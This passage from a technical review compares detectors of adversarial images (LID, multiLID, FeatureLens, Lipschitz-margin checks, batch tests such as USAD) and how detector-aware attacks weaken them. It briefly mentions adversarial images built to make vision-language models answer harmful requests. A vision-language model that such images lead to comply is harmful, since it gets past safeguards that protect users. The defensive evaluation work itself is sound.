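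They also argue that other attacks beat AutoAttack even when the attacker chooses the best ε. This is true on CIFAR-10 with feature maps, where at most 19% of AutoAttack images (at ε = 1/255) fooled the classifier and escaped the random forest detector, compared with 41% for CW and 47% for DeepFool. It is not true for the pixel detector on ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, where the figures were 55% for AutoAttack at 1/255, 46% for CW and 48% for DeepFool. All three are about what a detector that guessed at random would allow.

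They also argue that image size affects detection. At 8/255, the pixel detector's F1 for PGD rose from 0.79 on 32 × 32 ImageNet images to 0.83 at 64 × 64 and 0.91 at 128 × 128, because a larger image gives the detector more altered values to work with. Detection of DeepFool and CW stayed near chance at every size. Larger images gave no consistent benefit for the feature-map detector against AutoAttack at 1/255, where F1 was 0.89, 0.90 and 0.81 at the three sizes.

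Features matter most at that small budget. On the 32 × 32 ImageNet images, the pixel detector caught 51% of AutoAttack images at 1/255 with about 52% false alarms, while the feature-map detector caught 94% with about 16%. The network can amplify a change that is too faint to detect in the photograph's frequencies, leaving a clear pattern in the feature maps.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, cites this criticism as one reason for measuring robustness mainly with FGSM and PGD. The other reason is that AutoAttack pushes nearly all ordinary models below 10% accuracy, which leaves little difference between them to measure.

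### multiLID

*Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection* (Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper, 2022) introduced multiLID, a detector that uses classifier features and closes the gap between the two kinds of attack, at least when it is trained on the attack it has to detect. It builds on LID, which averages over an image's nearest neighbours to give one number per layer. MultiLID keeps a separate value for each neighbour, so with 13 layers and 20 neighbours, the detector receives 260 numbers per image instead of 13.

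The average can hide differences between images. An image with three neighbours at distance 1.82 and one at 4 has the same LID as an image with neighbours at 1, 2, 3 and 4, but the separate values that go into the average distinguish the two.

The table compares AUROCs for LID and multiLID. The last column covers every dataset and network that Lorenz and colleagues tested, including a second type of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

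| Attack | LID, CIFAR-10 | LID, CIFAR-100 | LID, ImageNet | multiLID with random forest, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.891 | 1.000 |
| BIM | 0.969 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| PGD | 0.991 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| AutoAttack | 0.967 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DeepFool | 0.947 | 0.607 | 0.603 | 1.000 |
| CW | 0.912 | 0.563 | 0.620 | 1.000 |

With plain LID, DeepFool and CW are the two hardest attacks to detect in every column, as they were for Lee and colleagues in 2018. With multiLID, they are no longer harder to detect than the others, and even a logistic regression on the separate distances has an AUROC of at least 0.998 against both. The features of these minimum-norm attacks therefore contain enough information to detect them, but LID loses much of it by averaging the distances.

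LID's results also depend on which layers it uses. On one CIFAR-10 network, switching plain LID from the convolutional layers used in an earlier study to the last activations of each block raised its AUROC from 0.738 to 0.930 for PGD and from 0.812 to 0.988 for CW. Layer choice may also explain why two papers from the same group report conflicting results on CIFAR-10. The frequency-domain paper reports an F1 near 0.5 for LID on AutoAttack's components, while the multiLID paper reports 0.894 for AutoAttack on the same type of network.

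The perfect scores on six attacks should be read with caution because the training and test images came from the same attack with the same settings, so any consistent difference between clean and attacked images would help detection. Lorenz and colleagues write that they do not claim to have solved the problem, and that real use would require tests against attackers who disguise their images.

### Training on one attack and testing on another

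The multiLID paper also reports how well plain LID with a random forest transfers between attacks. Each cell gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10, followed by the share of images classified correctly at the threshold learned in training.

| Trained on | FGSM | BIM | PGD | AutoAttack | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | – | 0.741 / 58% | 0.753 / 59% | 0.835 / 62% | 0.776 / 59% | 0.743 / 55% |
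| BIM | 0.938 / 79% | – | 1.000 / 93% | 0.923 / 87% | 0.999 / 80% | 0.996 / 72% |
| PGD | 0.924 / 77% | 1.000 / 94% | – | 0.900 / 84% | 0.993 / 82% | 0.996 / 75% |
| AutoAttack | 0.910 / 81% | 0.881 / 73% | 0.867 / 70% | – | 0.796 / 61% | 0.738 / 53% |

AUROC varied between runs by as much as 0.20 for some cells, so small differences mean little. The contrast between FGSM and BIM is larger. A detector trained on BIM has an AUROC of 0.938 on FGSM, but one trained on FGSM has only 0.741 on BIM.

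An asymmetry like this can arise when one attack changes a measurement that the other does not. Suppose a detector uses two independent measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1. FGSM raises the first by 4 and the second by 2, while BIM raises only the second, also by 2. A linear detector trained on FGSM gives the first measurement twice the weight of the second. Its AUROC is above 0.99 on FGSM but only 0.74 on BIM, where the first measurement contributes only noise. A detector trained on BIM ignores the first measurement and has an AUROC of 0.92 on both attacks. In this example, training on FGSM transfers worse even though FGSM is the easier attack to detect.

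A low value in one direction therefore doesn't mean that the tested attack is hard to detect. BIM, for example, is easy to detect after training on PGD. The rows matter more than the columns to a defender, who can choose the training attack but not the test attack.

When trained on BIM, the detector ranks CW images above clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.996, but it classifies only 72% of images correctly because its threshold does not carry over to CW. On ImageNet, the AUROC for the same two attacks is 0.943 and the accuracy is 51%. A defender could lower the threshold if some CW images were available, but then the attack would no longer be unseen.

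The classifier trained on the features also has a large effect. Replacing the random forest with logistic regression lowers the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 1.000 to 0.527 when the detector is trained on BIM and tested on PGD. On ImageNet, logistic regression trained on DeepFool has an AUROC of 0.000 on AutoAttack. This reverses the ranking even more completely than Ma and colleagues saw with dropout uncertainty.

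### FeatureLens and other methods for unseen attacks

*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses no classifier features, to try to avoid depending on any particular network. Its detector computes 51 numbers from the image: nine describe its frequencies, 39 describe the strength and direction of its brightness gradients, two describe its edges and texture, and one is its MMD from a set of normal images. A small classifier then decides whether the image is adversarial. When the detector is trained and tested on the same attack, its accuracy is between 97.8% and 99.9% for FGSM, PGD and CW.

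The results for PGD and CW show how an asymmetry can depend on the classifier. Each cell gives accuracy and AUROC.

| Classifier | Trained on PGD, tested on CW | Trained on CW, tested on PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 98.0% / 0.987 | 98.4% / 0.987 |
| Small neural network | 95.8% / 0.994 | 99.3% / 0.999 |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 91.6% / 0.998 | 99.4% / 0.999 |

XGBoost loses nearly eight percentage points of accuracy when trained on PGD and tested on CW, but its AUROC is almost the same as in the reverse direction. The drop in accuracy therefore comes from the threshold, not from missing information. PGD images may lie further from clean ones in these measurements, so a classifier trained on them would set its threshold too far from the clean images to catch some CW images. If nearly all the errors are misses, XGBoost misses about 17% of CW images.

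After training on CW, XGBoost detects it with 99.7% accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the Fourier detectors' chance-level results. FeatureLens uses more kinds of measurement, and its CW perturbations may have been larger. The clean and attacked images may also have differed in some way unrelated to the attack, such as resizing or file compression, which measurements of frequency and texture would detect easily. Running clean images through the same software and saving them in the same format as the attacked images would test this.

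Yang and colleagues also tested images designed to make vision-language models answer harmful requests. As in other tests, accuracy rose with the attack budget, from 86.8% at 16/255 to 92.4% at 32/255 and 94.8% at 64/255. Even the smallest of these budgets is twice the usual 8/255. They also prove that a linear classifier can separate an image from its attacked version if the attack moves the measurements by more than their normal variation. It is still unknown whether small attacks do this, so the proof does not establish how small a change the method can detect.

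Two other methods reduce the need for examples of the real attack. Yang and colleagues say that perturbation forgery (Qian Wang and colleagues, 2025) models the distribution of gradient noise and trains a detector on artificial adversarial data. The expected perturbation score (Shuhai Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model trained on natural images. The model estimates which small change would make each noisy copy of an input more probable. The detector averages these estimates over many noise levels and uses MMD to compare the average with those of clean images.

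### The Lipschitz-margin detector

A detector can also avoid learning from attacks by using a property that every successful small perturbation must share. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, used the margin q, the lead of the predicted class over the runner-up. An attack that changes the label must first remove the original lead q(x) and then build up the new lead q(x̂). If the network's outputs move by at most L per unit of ℓ2 change in the image, the difference between two outputs moves by at most √2·L. Therefore

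q(x) + q(x̂) ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂

and since q(x) is never negative, an attack within the budget ε cannot end with a margin above √2·L·ε. The detector flags every input whose margin is below that limit. With L = 1 and ε = 0.3, the limit is 0.42. The guarantee holds for FGSM, PGD, CW or any other method, as long as the perturbation stays within ε.

It requires a known L, which ordinary networks lack. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate it by attacking the incoming image z with ten steps of BIM inside a ball of radius ε, which gives a second image z′. With margins measured for the class that the network predicts for z, the estimate and the rule are

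L′ = (q(z) − q(z′)) / (√2 · ε)
flag z if q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2 · L′ · ε

Substituting the estimate into the rule reduces it to q(z′) ≤ 0, so the detector flags an input exactly when the second attack removes the predicted class's lead within a distance of ε. It works like the counter-attack detector of Rottmann and colleagues, with the declared budget as its threshold.

This simpler form explains both the detection rates and the false alarms. When an attack within ε succeeds, the original image is within ε of the attacked one and has a different label, so a good enough search will find a label change. But the same search also finds a label change for every clean image within ε of a boundary. The table gives false-alarm rates at the settings where the detectors caught at least 97% of BIM images. SortNet is a network built so that L = 1. Its column uses the guaranteed rule, and the other columns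 use the estimate.

| ℓ2 budget ε | SortNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B-16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 29.5% | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% | 74.8% | 24.6% | 6.5% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 92.7% | 34.4% | 14.0% |
| 1.0 | 95.0% | 99.6% | 54.8% | 25.0% |

The Lipschitz-margin detector raises more false alarms as the defender declares a larger budget, whereas the Fourier detectors raise more as the attack gets smaller. On VGG16, an ordinary convolutional network, it flags 55% of clean images even at a budget of 0.2, roughly the size of a typical CW perturbation on CIFAR-10, and 75% at 0.3. Rottmann and colleagues' detector raised far fewer false alarms because its threshold had to cover only images extremely close to a boundary, while the Lipschitz-margin detector must also catch attacks that use the whole budget to move past the boundary.

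The choice of attack made little difference to the detection rate. At ε = 0.05 on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 99.8% of FGSM images, all PGD and BIM images, and 98.8% of CW images. A passage in the paper's appendix gives CIFAR-10 detection rates between 69% and 96%, which do not match its tables.

Zhang and colleagues call a detection certified when L′ is at least the value the inequality requires. On VGG16, 62% to 82% of successful attacks met this condition. But calculating the required value takes the clean original input, which a defender does not have, so a defender cannot tell which detections are certified.

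Training the classifier to resist attacks moves its decision boundaries away from clean images and reduces the detector's false alarms. On an adversarially trained VGG16, the false alarm rate at ε = 0.5 fell from 92.7% to 29.8%, while the detector still caught 98.4% of PGD images. On the ordinary VGG16, false alarms are still too frequent for practical use under an ℓ∞ budget. A variant of the detector caught every attack at 2/255, a quarter of the usual AutoAttack budget, but flagged 90.5% of clean images.

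## What comparisons across fixed attacks can and cannot show

On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, SAMMD detects 83% of PGD batches at 4/255 but only 48% of CW batches. These rates compare the attacks only under SAMMD, and a different test can change which attack is harder to detect. On CIFAR-100, for example, plain LID barely beat chance on CW images, while multiLID, which keeps the same distances without averaging them, separated them perfectly from clean images.

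A detection rate is a lower limit on how detectable an attack is, because a better test may exist, and an upper limit on the protection the test offers, because a better attack may exist. Neither limit is enough to rank attacks by how hard they are to detect.

### The same experiment run twice

Zhou and colleagues measured SAMMD at 4/255 twice, once in their main comparison and once as the baseline for their transfer experiment. Both runs used a ResNet-18, batches of 50 and 1,000 repetitions.

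| Attack | Main comparison | Transfer baseline | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.986 | 0.995 | +0.009 |
| BIM | 0.792 | 0.689 | −0.103 |
| CW | 0.478 | 0.434 | −0.044 |
| FGSM | 0.682 | 0.610 | −0.072 |
| PGD | 0.832 | 0.562 | −0.270 |

PGD drops from second place to fourth, behind BIM and FGSM, and its lead over CW shrinks from 0.354 to 0.128. Random sampling of batches cannot explain a change of 0.27, which is about 14 times its standard error. The cause could be a new random start for PGD, different kernel tuning or another trained copy of the network. The average change across the five attacks is 0.10, so a gap of that size between two attacks in a single table is weak evidence of a real difference.

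PCD's results differ even more. Against PGD at 3/255, its power is 0.924 in the main comparison but 0.313 in a later experiment with 100 reference images. The main comparison appears to have used 50, and adding more should raise power, as it seems to have done for VD at 1/255 (from 0.653 to 0.769). Zhou and colleagues use PCD with either of two kernels, which may explain part of the gap.

### Attacks that differ in several ways

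*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) presents a single-input detector that treats activations from four stages of a network as a small graph. A defender who replaces the network can keep most of the detector. The paper tests the detector against four attacks that take it into account, all at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The table gives the mean AUROC and its standard deviation over three random seeds.

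| Attack | Steps | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 0.836 ± 0.023 |
| PGD | 20 | 0.874 ± 0.011 |
| CW-style, fixed budget | 40 | 0.885 ± 0.010 |
| APGD-style | 100 | 0.912 ± 0.007 |

The AUROC rises with the number of steps. The CW-style attack uses a different loss from PGD and twice as many steps, so the table cannot show which change makes it slightly easier to detect. The 0.011 difference in AUROC between the two attacks is also no larger than the variation between seeds.

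Giving every attack the same number of steps would not fully solve the problem. After five steps, one attack may be close to its best result while another is still far from it. Settings within one attack also matter. When Lu and colleagues raised CW's confidence parameter from 0 to 40, LID's AUROC fell from 0.991 to 0.829, a larger difference than many reported between attacks.

### Keeping only successful attacks

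Zhou and colleagues test only images that fool the network, so a batch test may respond partly to which photographs an attack succeeds on.

The detection rate among successful attacks also leaves out how often the attack succeeds, which a defender needs to know too. Suppose a weak attack fools the network on 10% of photographs and the detector misses 80% of those, while a strong attack fools it on 90% and the detector misses 20% of those. The detector misses successful weak attacks four times as often, but the weak attack gets only 8% of all photographs past both the network and the detector, compared with 18% for the strong one.

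### Power close to 1

At 8/255, PCD, VD and USAD detect every batch from all five attacks on the ResNet-18, so these results can't be used to rank the attacks. Suppose a test statistic follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the test raises an alarm above 1.645. An attack that shifts the statistic by 5 gives a power of 0.9996, and one that shifts it by 50 gives a power of 1.000. The second shift is ten times larger, so detecting it takes a hundredth of the effective sample size.

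The same problem occurs at the low end of the scale. At 1/255 on ResNet-50, SAMMD detects 5.1% of FGSM batches and 5.5% of CW batches, which is about how often it flags clean batches.

A more informative comparison would report how many images a test needs to reach, for example, 80% power against each attack.

### Too few networks

Repeating an experiment a thousand times on one network gives a precise estimate for that network, but it does not measure how much the result varies between networks. For a general claim about two attacks, each separately trained network counts as roughly one observation.

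If neither attack were harder to detect in general, each would be equally likely to be the harder one on any given network. The same attack would then be harder on all five networks by chance 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25% of the time. Unanimous results from five networks therefore don't meet the usual 5% standard, and at least six networks are needed.

Zhou and colleagues tested five networks, and their results vary by network. At 4/255, SAMMD detects BIM more often than CW on ResNet-18, less often on ResNet-50 and the two WideResNets, and equally often on the transformer. The two WideResNets share a design and a training set, so they provide less information than two unrelated networks would.

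### A matched comparison

A fair comparison of PGD and CW would separate the size of the perturbation from how far the image goes past the decision boundary. Original CW images are usually both small in perturbation and close to the boundary, while PGD images at a large budget are neither. A researcher could separate the two effects with three groups of images:

| Group | Perturbation | Position |
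|---|---|---|
| A | small | just past the boundary |
| B | large | just past the boundary |
| C | large | deep inside the wrong class |

If a test detects B more often than A, the size of the perturbation affects detection. If it detects C more often than B, how deep the image goes into the wrong class also affects detection. A fourth group, with small perturbations that go deep into the wrong class, may not exist for most photographs, because reaching that depth requires a larger change.

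The rest of the design would deal with the other confounds:

1. Train at least six networks separately, with several designs, and attack the same photographs on each.
2. Run every attack until additional steps stop changing the result.
3. Keep the photographs on which all the attacks succeed, and report how many that leaves out.
4. Test batches of the unaltered originals, to measure the effect of selecting those photographs, and batches with random noise of the same size as the perturbations.
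5. Tune any kernel on attacks other than those in the comparison.
6. Choose batch sizes that keep power well away from both 1 and the false-alarm rate.
7. Compare the attacks within each network, then across networks.

If a comparison keeps only the photographs on which every attack succeeds, one attack with a 10% success rate limits it to at most 10% of the photographs, and those are probably unusual. A perturbation budget at which every attack usually succeeds would reduce this problem. Grouping photographs by how far the true class led before the attack would show how much of the problem remains.

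### False alarms from harmless changes

A batch test checks whether two sets of images come from the same distribution, so it can also flag clean images that come from a different one. Zhou and colleagues examined this with CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of clean photographs, where PCD and VD flagged 7.8% and 9.8% of batches instead of the intended 5%. The two statistics separated these clean batches from PGD batches at 4/255 with an AUROC of 0.9996 for PCD and 1.0000 for VD. With a stricter threshold that flagged only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches, PCD still detected 99.57% of PGD batches and VD 99.93%.

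The results suggest that a defender can tolerate small, harmless changes and still detect this attack, but they cover only one such change and one attack that both statistics already detect easily. A stricter threshold would reduce detection more at 1/255, where VD detects only 26% of AutoAttack batches at the ordinary threshold. The defender also needs examples of acceptable changes in advance to set the stricter threshold.

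Larger batches make false alarms of this kind more common. Zhou and colleagues prove that VD's power tends to 1 as both samples grow if their distributions differ in spread, whatever the cause. With 100 reference images and batches of 50, VD flags 9.75% of CIFAR-10.1 batches. If the excess over 5% comes from a fixed difference in spread, and the estimate of that difference is normally distributed, the rate would rise to about 69% with 1,000 reference images and batches of 1,000. Larger batches help to find diluted attacks, but at that rate the test would be nearly useless without a new threshold.

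Ordinary data also changes over time. Bayram and Cordy (2026), in *Feature-Context Consistency*, studied this in a different setting, fraud detection in networks of Ethereum wallets and Reddit users. Their detector compares each account's features with those of its neighbours. After 20 steps of simulated drift, it wrongly flagged about 6% of legitimate accounts on one network and 7% on the other, while a simpler detector that ignored the neighbours flagged 89% to 100%. When they also added 10% more connections between accounts, their detector's false-alarm rate rose to about 13% on both networks. Resetting the threshold on current data brought it back to 5%.

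They also trained the detector on Ethereum data up to 2017 and ran it, unchanged, on data from 2018. Its false-alarm rate stayed at or below 5%. This test is closer to real operating conditions than a photograph benchmark, but it still replays recorded transactions with constructed attacks. Zhou and colleagues intend USAD for companies that monitor requests to their own models, but they evaluated it on standard image and video datasets, not on a live service.

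### When adversarial inputs are rare

Suppose ten of 1,000 inputs are adversarial. A single-input detector with a 5% false-alarm rate flags about 50 of the 990 clean inputs. Even if it catches all ten adversarial inputs, only about 10 of its 60 alarms, or 17%, are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1%. If only one of the 1,000 inputs were adversarial and the detector caught it, about 2% of the alarms would be correct at the 5% rate.

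For a batch test, the result depends on where the ten inputs are. Zhou and colleagues' dilution experiments, which used PGD, give an idea of the range:

| Arrangement of the ten inputs | Adversarial share | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| All in one batch of 50 | 20% | VD 78%, USAD 35% (at 4/255) |
| One in each of ten batches of 50 | 2% | USAD 5% per batch (at 8/255) |
| One batch of 1,000 | 1% | USAD 7% (at 8/255) |

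If all ten are in one batch, the 19 clean batches produce 0.95 false alarms on average, so about 45% of VD's alarms and 27% of USAD's are correct. If the ten are spread out, USAD raises alarms little or no more often than it does on clean data, even though it detects every undiluted batch at 8/255.

When a test flags a batch, the defender also has to find the adversarial images in it. Zhou and colleagues show how to split VD and PCD into contributions from individual images, and a defender could use these to decide which images to inspect first. The false-alarm guarantee still applies only to the batch.

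High traffic requires a much stricter threshold. A service that receives a million images a day in batches of 50 runs 20,000 tests, and at a 5% false-alarm rate it gets 1,000 false alarms. Reducing this to one a day requires a rate of 0.005%. A permutation test needs at least 19,999 shuffles to reach that rate; Zhou and colleagues used 100. The stricter threshold also detects fewer attacks. If the test statistic follows a bell curve, a test that detects an attack 95% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate would detect it only about 27% of the time at 0.005%.

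### Attackers who know the detector

Test power rises with the budget ε against most of the standard attacks, which ignore the detector. But power can only fall or stay the same as ε grows against the best possible detector-aware attack, because every perturbation allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 8/255.

On ResNet-50, USAD detects every FGSM batch at 8/255 but only 13.5% at 1/255. It would therefore not necessarily detect every attacker limited to 8/255, because an attacker could choose a smaller perturbation. A smaller perturbation may fool the network on fewer images, but on ImageNet the drop can be slight. In one of Lorenz and colleagues' experiments, AutoAttack at 1/255 still fooled the network on 99.9% of images.

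Bayram and Cordy measured the opposite trend. Their detector had an AUROC of at least 0.96 against four kinds of attack made without access to its internal workings. Against a detector-aware attack on the Ethereum data, the AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.66 as ε rose from 0.01 to 0.5. On the Reddit data, it was 0.42 at ε = 0.1 and 0.07 at ε = 0.5, so the detector usually ranked attacking accounts as less suspicious than legitimate ones. These values of ε limit changes to account features and neighbourhood data, so they cannot be compared with pixel budgets.

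For images, Zhou and colleagues ran a separate detector-aware version of PGD against each of their tests. The table gives test power at 4/255 on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18.

| Test | Attack | 10 images | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCD | ordinary PGD | 0.486 | 0.828 | 0.958 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| | detector-aware | 0.388 | 0.714 | 0.768 | 0.882 | 0.914 |
| VD | ordinary PGD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
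| | detector-aware | 0.186 | 0.326 | 0.416 | 0.546 | 0.614 |
| USAD | ordinary PGD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | detector-aware | 0.818 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With ten images, VD's power falls from 1.000 against ordinary PGD to 0.186 against the detector-aware versions, while PCD's falls by only about a fifth, from 0.486 to 0.388, so the ranking of the two tests reverses. Results on fixed attacks can therefore mislead a defender about both which test to use and how well it will work.

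USAD's power of 0.818 with ten images, under an attack aimed at it, is surprisingly high for a combination of VD and PCD. PCD detects only 49% of batches of that size even under ordinary PGD, so much of USAD's power probably comes from VD. But an attack aimed at VD reduced VD's power to 0.186, so a stronger attack on USAD might reduce its power below 0.818.

A second detector-aware attack, based on CW, supports this caution. USAD detected 44.8% of batches of 50 images and PCD detected 41.5%, whereas USAD had detected every batch of that size from the PGD-based attack. Perturbation forgery, the single-input detector that Zhou and colleagues tested alongside them, detected none of the images designed to evade it. That comparison favours the batch tests, which can combine weak signals from 50 images. The perturbations were also extremely small, with a mean ℓ2 size of 0.072. Spread evenly over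 a CIFAR-10 image, that is about a third of one brightness level, so saving the images in whole levels might remove many of the perturbations.

Gao and colleagues reported more encouraging results for SAMMD in 2021. They made one set of images by attacking only the test and another by attacking both the test and the classifier. The first set fooled a ResNet-18 classifier 89.08% of the time and the second 61.34%, compared with 100% for ordinary adversarial examples. They report that SAMMD still detected both sets, and conclude that evading the test makes an attack less effective against the classifier. Oddly, though, the images made by attacking both fooled the classifier less often than those made by attacking only the test. Both attacks also targeted a version of the test with a fixed kernel, while SAMMD retunes its kernel on part of the incoming data. The result therefore does not cover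 an attacker who accounts for the retuning.

GraphRectify's overall AUROC under detector-aware attacks was 0.877, even though the classifier labelled only about 9% of the attacked images correctly. At a fixed threshold, the detector classified 70.8% of inputs correctly. If clean and adversarial scores followed bell curves of equal width and there were equal numbers of each, a detector with an AUROC of 0.877 could classify about 79% correctly at the best threshold, so part of the detector's error probably comes from the choice of threshold.

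The most thorough of the four attacks, with 100 steps, was the easiest for GraphRectify to detect. A more thorough search for ways past the detector should make detection harder, so the additional steps may have served mainly to fool the classifier. Vashagh and Razavi-Far acknowledge that they tested only a fixed set of detector-aware attacks under one norm, and they call for stronger ones. Detector-aware attacks make an evaluation more demanding, but a detector that withstands four of them may still fail against a fifth. In their 2017 study, Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detectors they examined by designing attacks for each.

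### Tramèr's theorem

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) as Hard as Classifying Them* (Florian Tramèr, 2022) explains why a general guarantee is so hard to obtain. Tramèr considers a classifier with a detector that can either accept an image and its label or reject the image. A photograph counts as a failure in either of two cases:

- The system rejects the unaltered photograph or gives it the wrong label.
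- Some change of size ε or less makes the system accept a wrong label.

If the share of failures is r, Tramèr proves that one can build a classifier with no reject option that errs on at most a share r of photographs under any change of up to ε/2. The new classifier works as follows:

1. It receives an image z that lies within ε/2 of an unknown clean photograph x.
2. It searches all images within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts. Unless x is a failure, the search will succeed, because x itself is such an image.
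3. It returns the label of the accepted image it finds. That image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label must be correct unless x is a failure.

The proof assumes that distances obey the triangle inequality, as they do under all the norms used for adversarial examples. It also assumes unlimited computing time, because it involves searching every nearby image, which is impractical. The detector must handle every perturbation within ε, including those that no known attack produces. The title includes the word "nearly" because the distance is halved and the search is impractical.

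Suppose a network labels 95% of clean photographs correctly, and its detector rejects 5% of clean photographs and catches every successful attack within 8/255. Together they fail on at most 10% of photographs, so the theorem implies a classifier that is at least 90% accurate under any change of up to 4/255. Tramèr applied this check to 13 published detectors and found that the claimed results for 11 of them would imply classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. This does not prove the claims false, but it makes them implausible if they are meant to cover every possible attack. The theorem does not cast the same doubt on claims of detecting FGSM or PGD with known settings.

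Zhou and colleagues reply that batch tests have a different task. A batch test evaluates images as a group, with a controlled false-alarm rate and high power, but does not classify each one separately. USAD, for instance, is not meant to catch a single adversarial image among 50.

The same proof can be adapted to whole batches, however, by treating a batch as one large input and measuring the distance between two batches by the largest change to any image. Suppose a test accepts 95% of clean batches and, however an attacker changes the images within 4/255, never accepts a batch in which the network mislabels more than 20% of them. A search over nearby batches would then label at least 80% of the images correctly in 95% of batches, under any changes of up to 2/255. A guarantee against every attacker would therefore still imply a robust way to classify most of the images. USAD's results against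 particular attacks do not provide such a guarantee.
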